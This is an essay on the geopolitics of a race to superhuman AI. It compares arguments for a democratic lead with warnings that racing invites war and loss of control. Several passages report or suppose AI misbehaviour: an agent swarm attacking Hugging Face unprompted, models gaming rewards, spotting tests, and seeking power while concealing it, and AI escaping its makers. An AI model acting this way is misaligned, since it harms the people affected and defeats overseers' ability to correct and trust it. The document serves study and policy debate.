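# If an Authoritarian State Controls the First Superhuman AI: The Risk, the Race and Who Owns the Gains

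## What it means for a state to control the first superhuman AI

Several large companies, including OpenAI and Meta in the United States and Alibaba in China, are openly trying to build AI that would do nearly all intellectual work as well as people or far better. If one of them succeeds well before the rest, the state that controls its system might gain wealth and military strength that no other country could match. Many writers fear this outcome most if the state is authoritarian, meaning that its rulers face neither a free election nor a court that can overrule them. The usual example is China, where one party commands the government, army and courts, followed by Russia. Other writers think this fear is itself dangerous because it gives every government a reason to hurry.

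### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a capable human. An AGI could, for example, both prepare a company's tax return and check the design of a bridge. A chess program is not an AGI because it can only play chess. Definitions differ on how capable the AI must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires the level of the most competent humans, and notes that a few scholars think AGI has already arrived.

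Superhuman AI, often called superintelligence in the literature, far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It might take an afternoon to find a vaccine that the world's best laboratory would need ten years to find, and it might outperform the best generals, lawyers and engineers by just as much. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

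Both kinds of system need compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculations run on them, for training and use. A thief who copied a finished model would still need a building full of chips to run it at scale, and a state with twice as many chips could run roughly twice as many copies at once.

The step from AGI to superhuman AI could be short, because AI research is intellectual work. Once AI systems do that work, each improvement can make the next one quicker. The resulting rapid, self-reinforcing progress would be an intelligence explosion. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory's first big improvement takes twelve months and that each improvement halves the time to the next. The laboratory finishes its second improvement after 18 months, its third after 21 and its fourth after 22 and a half. A rival on the same path, six months behind, has by then finished only one. The rival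 is still six months behind, but the gap in ability has grown from one improvement to three. If a shortage of chips, for instance, then stops the leader, the rival catches up six months later.

Researchers disagree about whether anything like this will happen. Rendall and colleagues describe several feedback loops that could reinforce one another, in which AI improves AI software, chip design and chip manufacturing capacity. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, answer that even a brilliant idea still has to go through procurement and production.

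A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chose to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term familiar in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A laboratory can be well ahead of its rivals without having such an advantage. A state would have one if its AI could shut down every rival's missile command before anyone could give the order to fire, even if it never did so.

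In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe how believers expect a state's lead in AI to let it neutralise its opponents easily. (Andrea Miotti, a co-author, heads ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.) Automated research would widen the lead, which would then yield missile shields, drone swarms and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's power to retaliate. All of this depends on the people who operate such a system being able to keep it under their control, an assumption that Amadori and colleagues single out as central.

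### Owning, commanding and directing

A state can control a superhuman AI in several senses. It may own the system, either by holding shares in the company or by owning the chips and the trained model directly. It may command the firm that runs the system, so that the managers do what officials tell them, whoever holds the shares. Or it may direct the AI itself by deciding which aims its makers train into it, whose instructions take priority, and what it refuses to do.

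Even in ordinary times, the American government can command companies it does not own. Private investors own the leading American AI companies, but President Donald Trump wrote in a September 2026 social media post, quoted in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026), that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he added that the administration had stopped the AI company Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The rulers of China and Russia have more direct means of control, from party committees inside companies to prison for an owner who resists.

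*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same distinction with four scenarios for who might come to control AI. It was published by RAND, an American policy institute that does much of its work for the US government, and its researchers discussed the scenarios with technologists, policymakers and scholars. In the first, American companies carry on with little regulation. In the second, the US government takes over data centres, algorithms and talent, partly through nationalisation. In the third, called a "Chinese surprise", Huawei, Baidu and a Beijing research academy announce a breakthrough after years of government funding and shared computing. In the fourth, an international consortium of governments and firms takes the lead. Only the second scenario requires a state to acquire the industry. In the third, funding and shared infrastructure are enough, and the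 Chinese government does not have to buy the companies.

A state can decide what the world's most capable AI does even if it owns no part of the company that built it and manages almost none of its business. In a hypothetical case, a company called Meridian builds the first superhuman AI in a country without free elections. Its founders and some foreign pension funds own all the shares, and the interior ministry leaves prices, hiring and products to the managers. But a decree requires Meridian to train the system on rules written by five officials, and those rules override any instruction from a customer or the company. The system provides a new antibiotic when a hospital asks for one, but when a general asks for help removing the president, it refuses and alerts the ministry.

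A state can also own an AI without controlling it. The ministry might own Meridian outright while the engineers who trained the system had secretly made it loyal to themselves. There might also be a loss of control, in which the AI pursues aims its makers did not intend and they can no longer stop it. Ownership and government orders would then give the state very little power over the AI. A state with a decisive advantage, Rendall and colleagues write, could turn the anarchy of international relations into a hierarchy, but an AI that escaped its makers might put itself at the top of that hierarchy.

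Fear of that could make a government cautious, but caution could also make its system less competitive. In the South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, the editor Craig Addison guessed that a totalitarian government would be more likely than a company such as Google to keep a superintelligence locked up. A locked-up system would do worse against a rival's unconfined one. Addison was speculating at a time when most experts thought superintelligence was decades away, but the trade-off is real, because tighter limits on what a system may do may reduce what its owner gets out of it.

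### What the gains are

The gains are the income, knowledge, military strength and political power that superhuman AI would yield. They differ in how well they can be shared. A vaccine recipe works as well in a hundred countries as in one, but a missile shield loses much of its value to its owner once a rival has one too. Income can be divided among any number of people, but final authority over an army cannot be divided this way.

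For that reason, income and political power may end up with different people. Meridian's profits go to its founders and the pension funds, who might become the richest investors in history. Political power goes to whoever can dismiss the five officials, and the investors keep their fortune only as long as those people allow it. A ruler might also spread the income widely without sharing power, by taxing Meridian heavily and sending every household a generous monthly payment but giving none of them a vote.

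The same split can occur between countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI-focused investment fund, proposed in 2024 that the United States, once it was clearly winning, should offer China a deal. As Amadori and colleagues quote the proposal, China would accept a regime of non-proliferation in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. The United States would share some of the income and knowledge but keep its military lead.

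### Official statements, 2017 to 2026

Governments have talked about winning at AI for years, mostly without specifying who the winner would be or what the prize was.

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a national plan for AI. One of its stated purposes, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is to build a "first-mover advantage". The plan aims for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. These are targets for an industry rather than a superhuman machine, and the State Council conceded that China still lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory. The plan also called for AI to strengthen national defence and to help the authorities "grasp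 group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", which the planners thought essential to social stability.

Six weeks later, on 1 September, President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world". He was speaking in the Yaroslavl region, in a televised lesson for the start of the school year. More than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch online, according to the Kremlin's transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). The Associated Press, in *Putin* (2017), also reported that he thought it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how. A leader who did not expect to come first would have good reason to oppose a monopoly and promise to share.

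The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, went further than any other American statement. It came out on 19 November of that year with 32 recommendations. The first, The Washington Times (2024) reported, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. The commissioners defined AGI loosely. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes them as describing systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, which is AGI, but also as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superhuman AI.

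By 2026, the idea of an AI race was common in Washington. In July, at an event about electricity for data centres, President Trump predicted that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win, period", as IANS reported in *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland, a reporter asked Trump about slowing or regulating AI. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (AsiaOne, 2026). On 14 September he repeated the line online and, in the same series of posts, dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. "Whoever" could mean a country, a company or a president.

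By December 2026, AI systems outperformed human experts in many fields, though not yet in nearly all. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, were doing a growing share of building new AI. Rendall and colleagues think these developments may be the early stages of an intelligence explosion, and Amodei gave AI's growing ability to build its successors as one reason for slowing down.

### Four views

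Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion by whether people expect the technology's first owner to dominate everyone else, humanity to lose control of it, or the technology to replace much human labour without overturning the world order. The debate about authoritarian control divides people somewhat differently. Advocates of a democratic lead, such as Aschenbrenner, argue that the first state with superhuman AI may be able to dictate terms to all the others, so democracies must build it before China does. Opponents of racing, such as Rendall and colleagues, reply that the race is the greater danger, because it could end in war or loss of control whichever country was ahead. Sceptics doubt the premise of the call to race, since they expect spies, imitators and countermeasures to erode any lead before its holder could dominate anyone. A fourth group, which fears concentrated control in any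 country, accepts that a lead might last but denies that a democracy's government or companies could be trusted with it, because that much power would free its holder from the elections and courts that make a democracy safer.

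## The case that democracies must get there first

The case for a democratic lead rests on four premises. The first is that superhuman AI is only a few years away. The second is that its first owner will be able to dominate everyone else, militarily and economically. The third is that an authoritarian government in that position would use the AI to conquer other countries and make its rule at home permanent. The fourth is that only a country that is far ahead can slow down when the technology becomes dangerous without losing its lead. Advocates conclude that democracies should build superhuman AI first, and by a wide margin.

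The leading advocates also believe that superhuman AI could escape its makers' control, so their case depends heavily on the premise about slowing down. Without that premise, they would be recommending a race to build a machine they consider dangerous in anybody's hands.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known early statement of the case in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI around 2027, followed by an intelligence explosion.

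Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a lead means dominance is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no real advantage in numbers, but its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in AI would mean a lead of 20 or 30 years in weapons. He thinks a lead of a few months might suffice if the intelligence explosion were fast enough.

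He does not think nuclear weapons would protect the country that was behind. Better sensors could find its submarines, drones the size of mice could sabotage its launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles. This part of his argument rests on a forecast of what superhuman AI would invent. The Gulf War doesn't support it, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

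Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with such a system could replace soldiers and police with robots that never mutiny, and so escape the coups and revolts that brought down earlier dictatorships. He says he does not know whether China's leaders would try to conquer other countries, but he thinks the history of such regimes makes it unwise to count on their restraint. He wants power to stay with democracies because they can notice and correct their mistakes. This argument does not assume that democracies have better values, since he says nobody knows which values are right.

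Aschenbrenner thought China could still win the race to superhuman AI, though many people in 2024 believed that American export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad, had ruled this out. He thought China could make adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal the American algorithms. It might even steal a finished AI system that could do AI research, use it to run its own intelligence explosion with less caution, and overtake the United States. His most urgent demand was therefore that American laboratories improve their security.

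He also sees the lead as a way to manage the danger of the technology itself. In the middle of an intelligence explosion, a laboratory might need to stop for six months to check that it could still trust its systems. A laboratory with a two-year lead could pause that long and remain well ahead, but he thinks one with a two-month lead would almost certainly keep going.

He does not expect a treaty to achieve the same thing. He says arms control worked in the 1980s because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by secretly building more gained little, whereas a side that cheated and got a few months ahead in AI might win outright. He would therefore offer China the deal only once the United States is clearly winning.

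### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic had been making a similar argument for some time. After the Paris AI summit in 2025, it urged democracies to keep the lead and forecast that AI would resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. In May 2026 its paper *2028* turned the argument into a policy programme.

Anthropic describes a continuing contest on four fronts rather than a race with a finishing line. The fronts are intelligence (who develops the most capable models), domestic adoption (who puts them to best use in business and government), global distribution (whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on) and resilience (who stays politically stable while AI changes the economy). It says intelligence matters most, but that a country with slightly worse models could still come out ahead by adopting them faster and selling them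 more cheaply. Its case therefore depends less than Aschenbrenner's on a single decisive moment.

In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, the United States has tightened its export controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, with the lead growing. When an American laboratory makes a big advance that year, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world uses American AI, democracies write the rules, and the United States has the leverage to bring China into talks on AI safety.

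In the other scenario, Washington has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese laboratories train on smuggled American chips or rent them remotely in foreign data centres. They also rely on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese state then deploys its models faster than democracies do. Its hackers get deeper into foreign infrastructure, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries. Anthropic is therefore warning against near-parity, because China does not need the best model to do any of this.

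It also argues that a tie would be bad for safety. Companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

Anthropic asks for three things. The first is stricter control of chips and chipmaking equipment, including an end to remote access. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May. The second is action against distillation, including a law that makes it clearly illegal to harvest a model's outputs through fraudulent accounts. The third is government help in selling American AI abroad. Anthropic expects a lead in compute to grow, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and better models then help to build their successors. It thinks chips are the main thing China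 lacks, whereas Aschenbrenner thought China could get enough of them. Anthropic says only that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible".

Anthropic sells frontier models, and all three policies would help its business by holding back Chinese competitors, making its products harder to copy and finding it customers. The company has repeatedly stressed the importance of chips. Its representative Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate hearing that the one thing senators should remember was the importance of access to advanced AI chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). In January 2026 he wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies me", but he also named AI companies as "the next tier of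 risk", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

### A slowdown the length of the lead

Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 is in some tension with the rest of the case for democracies getting there first. He gave two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

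He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. They can learn much more from current models. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each company gives independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and compliance is verifiable.

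The last step is the least developed. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Anton Leicht and Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, point out that the science of verification is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. They also mention a statement in which nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies called for better tools. Amodei's expectations of China seem modest. According to Shultz's (2026) account of his CBS interview in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State*, the one agreement he thought the United States and China could probably reach was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

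Amodei therefore argues that American companies may slow down, but that the slowdown must be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that if they slowed by more, Chinese projects would pull ahead and then either lose control of their AI or, if they avoided that, be able to "militarily dominate democracies". To protect the lead, Amodei wants Washington to refuse China chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop smuggling, remote access and unauthorised distillation. He also wants AI companies to tighten their security.

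Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, finds the argument incomplete because Amodei does not say which capabilities the lead must cover, how large it must be, or how a better model would lead to military victory. Bauschard also objects that Amodei warns AI might escape human control, yet assumes it will obey when he discusses what China would do with it. Amodei can answer the second objection, since he thinks a Chinese lead would be bad whether or not China kept control of the AI. But an American project could lose control too, so this answer works only if American companies are more careful. Shultz doubts that they are, citing OpenAI's own reports of misbehaving models.

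The American lead may also be too short. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead. Under Amodei's rule, they could slow down until Chinese companies were about to catch up, and would then have to speed up again. But he wants a year or two for safety work, and in May Anthropic described the American lead only as "at least several months". Unless export controls lengthen the lead or China slows down too, American companies will use up their lead before they have the time he wants, and will end up in the close race that his own company considers worst for safety.

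In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He now described the international step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed a hotline the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents. For the United States, he proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

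### Does anyone spend the lead on safety?

The United States was ahead of China when Aschenbrenner wrote and was still ahead in September 2026, but during that time its companies mostly raced one another. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of barely regulated firms competing for customers and investors' money. A large national lead does not remove that pressure, because each company decides for itself whether to slow down, and one that slows alone loses its place to an American competitor.

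This is why Amodei's plan needs companies to coordinate, and Leicht and Singer list the obstacles. President Trump has shown no interest. Some developers have not agreed, and if even one major developer carried on, the risk would be almost as great. Some people argue that the president could use competition law to stop the companies from coordinating. Anthropic's motive is also in question. Karpf notes that the company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would probably stay ahead.

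People who want no safety rules at all can also use the race argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Someone who believes that would never give up any of a bigger lead to make AI safer.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses new models for its own research. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that 14-day waits throughout an intelligence explosion would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the same milestones by about two months and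 by three and a half to five months. Putting off one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would add only two or three days of delay. These are middle estimates from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the measures would produce delays of weeks or months.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. That fallback is close to Amodei's rule, so the two differ mainly on how hard alignment is and on whether to seek an agreement before relying on a lead.

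Amodei says Anthropic can best move its competitors towards safer practices when it is ahead, although he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company is then running two races at once, and that even the safest practices available are far from good enough. He still supports the three chip-control bills that Amodei backs.

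### Would a slowdown be a gift to China?

Other critics think any slowdown gives away the lead. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on which everyone else builds. He thinks Amodei's plan endangers both routes. He argues that China is already ahead in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. Amodei wants inspectors, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can withdraw a model that the public has already downloaded.

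Amodei's rule is meant to answer the charge about superintelligence, since American companies would stop slowing down before China could pass them. Others think America has even more room to slow down. The newsletter essay *America First* starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model and considers whether the United States could slow down alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* compares the burden of concrete safety demands, perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, with a tenfold American advantage in compute. That is a good reply to people who oppose testing requirements but a weaker one to Leavy, because Amodei wants to gain a year or two, which would be a much larger burden. A better reply to Leavy follows from Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories keep up partly by copying American models. If they do, slower American progress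 would give them less to copy, and they would slow down too.

Leavy's point about open-weight models is harder to answer, because Anthropic treats global distribution as one of the four fronts. In its bad scenario, poorer countries adopt Chinese models that are cheap and good enough. Anthropic wants Washington to promote American AI abroad but objects to open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. A customer who wants a free model to modify would still have reason to choose a Chinese one.

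### Would China accept second place?

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, gathered researchers who made the same complaint more calmly. One of them, Xiang Ligang, observed that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while proposing to restrict its chips and openly seeking to widen the American lead. Another pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These critics have a stake too, but Xiang's description of the plan is accurate.

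Leicht and Singer expect that Beijing's position may soften as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The incident hotline shows that the two governments can cooperate in limited ways while export controls remain in force, but reporting accidents does not require either side to slow down.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling China to get a deal that binds both countries. Anthropic instead expects Beijing to become more willing to talk once the United States has a large and lasting advantage. If Goldstein and Salib are right, China would still refuse any agreement that made that advantage permanent.

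China might also try to stop the American lead from growing. Bauschard warns that Beijing could see an overwhelming American advantage as a sign that its time to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which suggested that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if they thought American companies were close to AGI. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that whoever is behind will have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres before the lead becomes irreversible. He hopes that a rival who is certain of losing will bargain instead, but China would become certain only late in the race. Before then, it could see the lead growing and could still attack.

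## The case that racing is the greater danger

People can oppose racing and still worry about a Chinese lead. Rendall and colleagues call it reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. They object to racing because a country that tries to build superintelligence first may be overtaken or attacked by its rival, or may lose control of what it builds. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but Rendall and colleagues consider losing control potentially far worse because it could end in human extinction.

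### Being overtaken

At most one country can win the race, and a government that enters it cannot know that it will be the winner. By entering, it may also create the competitor it fears. If Washington keeps announcing that the first country with superhuman AI will rule the rest, Beijing has good reason to believe it and to put money, chips and spies into a project it might otherwise have left alone. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing yet, but they think it may feel compelled to if this idea spreads.

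A race also favours carelessness, because building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. If two countries are equally able, the one that skips the tests finishes first. When many groups can each act alone, the least cautious one decides how much risk everyone faces. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

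### Being attacked

A race could also lead to war, partly because faster military decisions would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. An army that expects its enemy to use AI will automate its own decisions to keep up. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker nuclear state might eventually let a machine decide when to launch. The Soviet Union came close to this with its "dead hand" system, built to retaliate even if an attack had killed the leadership.

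Misjudgement is another danger. A government can count its rival's missiles and bombers but not its AI capability, which existing tests measure imprecisely. Both sides might go to war expecting to win, for example because one does not know that the other has already hacked its systems.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) concentrates on nuclear weapons. If AI could find and disable a country's nuclear weapons, as Aschenbrenner expects, the country could no longer rely on the threat of retaliation. Even a false belief that the enemy has such AI could be dangerous, because a country that fears losing its weapons will prepare to fire them at short notice and will then have to take ambiguous warnings seriously.

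The country that is falling behind might also attack deliberately, as Aschenbrenner concedes. Suppose its spies report that a rival is months away from a system that could disarm it. Its nuclear weapons still protect it, so it can hit the rival's data centres and hope to deter the worst retaliation. Once the rival finishes the system, that protection may be gone. The rival can promise not to abuse its position, but nothing would hold it to the promise once it was strong enough to ignore everyone else. The government may therefore prefer a very dangerous attack now to permanent helplessness later.

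A state that is behind in the race might also believe it could keep a war small by attacking with hackers or conventional missiles. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the leading state would want to avoid nuclear war too, so an attacker could gamble on a limited response. The paper cites a war game about an AI race in which the trailing states regularly entered direct military conflict.

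Players in a war game risk nothing, however, and Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect more restraint from real governments. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over computer research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They also expect an AI race to make war over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

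Going slowly might not be safer in this respect, because it would prolong the ambiguous period before AGI. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about whether the greatest risk comes from that period or from the race itself.

### Losing control

Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want. The reward only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. A system can also behave well in training for reasons that will make it behave differently elsewhere. Tests may not reveal this, because frontier models can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without being shut down, so a system whose aims are slightly wrong has a reason to seek power and to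 hide that it is doing so. People might be able to stop it while it is still weaker than they are, but probably not after that.

Nobody knows how likely this is. In the 2023 expert survey, 40 per cent of researchers gave at least even odds that some kind of power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, according to Rendall and colleagues.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how a race raises the risk, whatever the risk was to begin with. If a race doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Laboratories under pressure will also move people and chips from safety research to making models more capable.

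Racing also makes safety tests less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable AI stays within the range the developer knows how to handle. A test can show that the next AI would fall outside that range, but the result is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

Amodei argues that safety researchers may need highly capable models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this for the sake of argument but say technical research would solve only part of the problem. An AI that does exactly what its makers want can still serve a tyrant or frighten a rival into war. People may also hand over so many decisions to obedient machines that they end up with little control. Laws, treaties and institutions could reduce these risks, but legislatures do not work faster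 as models improve.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman use these dangers to argue that the case for racing is inconsistent. For the sake of argument, they accept the premise of those who favor racing, that superhuman AI would be decisive in war, and ask what else would follow from it.

The argument has two premises. The first is that superhuman AI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Advocates of racing need both premises too, because they assume that winning is worth the risk and that a rival is trying to win.

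Katzke and Futerman derive three consequences:

- Rivals would see an American project as a threat to their existence, so they would have good reason to steal from it or attack it.
- An AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat its maker's army if it escaped. Moreover, the advantage would probably be decisive only if the AI improved too quickly for anyone else to keep up, which would leave very little time to learn how to control it.
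- The few people in command of the AI would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and voters. An American victory could therefore destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

So the better the reason to race, the more dangerous racing becomes.

They consider three ways in which a country might race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superhuman AI would mean, but then the country has no need to race them. It might keep the project secret, but spies and satellites would probably notice the data centres, the electricity use and the researchers. Or its rivals might be confident enough of winning not to attack, but then the race is so close that nobody has time for safety. Better security does not solve the problem. If spies can get into the project, the rival keeps pace by stealing (the Soviet Union got key information from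 the Manhattan Project). If they cannot, the rival is more likely to use force.

The argument depends on the premise that the first superhuman AI would give a decisive military advantage. If it would, a rival has a motive to attack, an escaped AI would be unstoppable, and the AI's controllers would be above the law. Anyone who expects AI to spread gradually, with several countries keeping roughly level, can reject all three consequences but also loses most of the reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner expects complete dominance, so his reason to hurry also commits him to these dangers. The argument applies less to Anthropic's four-front contest, although Amodei's warning that China might dominate democracies militarily relies on the same premise.

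The argument shows that a race for a decisive weapon would be very dangerous, but an advocate of racing can agree and still think that letting China have the weapon would be worse. Settling that disagreement requires estimating how likely each disaster is.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

One proposal would use the threat of attack to prevent the race. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's AI chief. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. No state would try to build superintelligence alone, they argued, if every state expected its rivals to disable such a project, by covert sabotage if possible, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres.

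MAIM depends on the country that is behind being willing to act. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that tempt states into preventive war and applies them to AGI. The revised study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's. This is a problem for MAIM, because its last resort is an attack to prevent another state's monopoly. Sabotage short of war may be easier to threaten but is less certain to work.

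The threat also works only on leaders who believe in powerful AI, and the same belief makes them more likely to attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 430* (2025) that this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because not telling leaders how much AI could change the world sounds crazy, but telling them may raise the odds of war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, expects China to be able to track American projects closely. But it notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. A government with those doubts would see little reason for sabotage.

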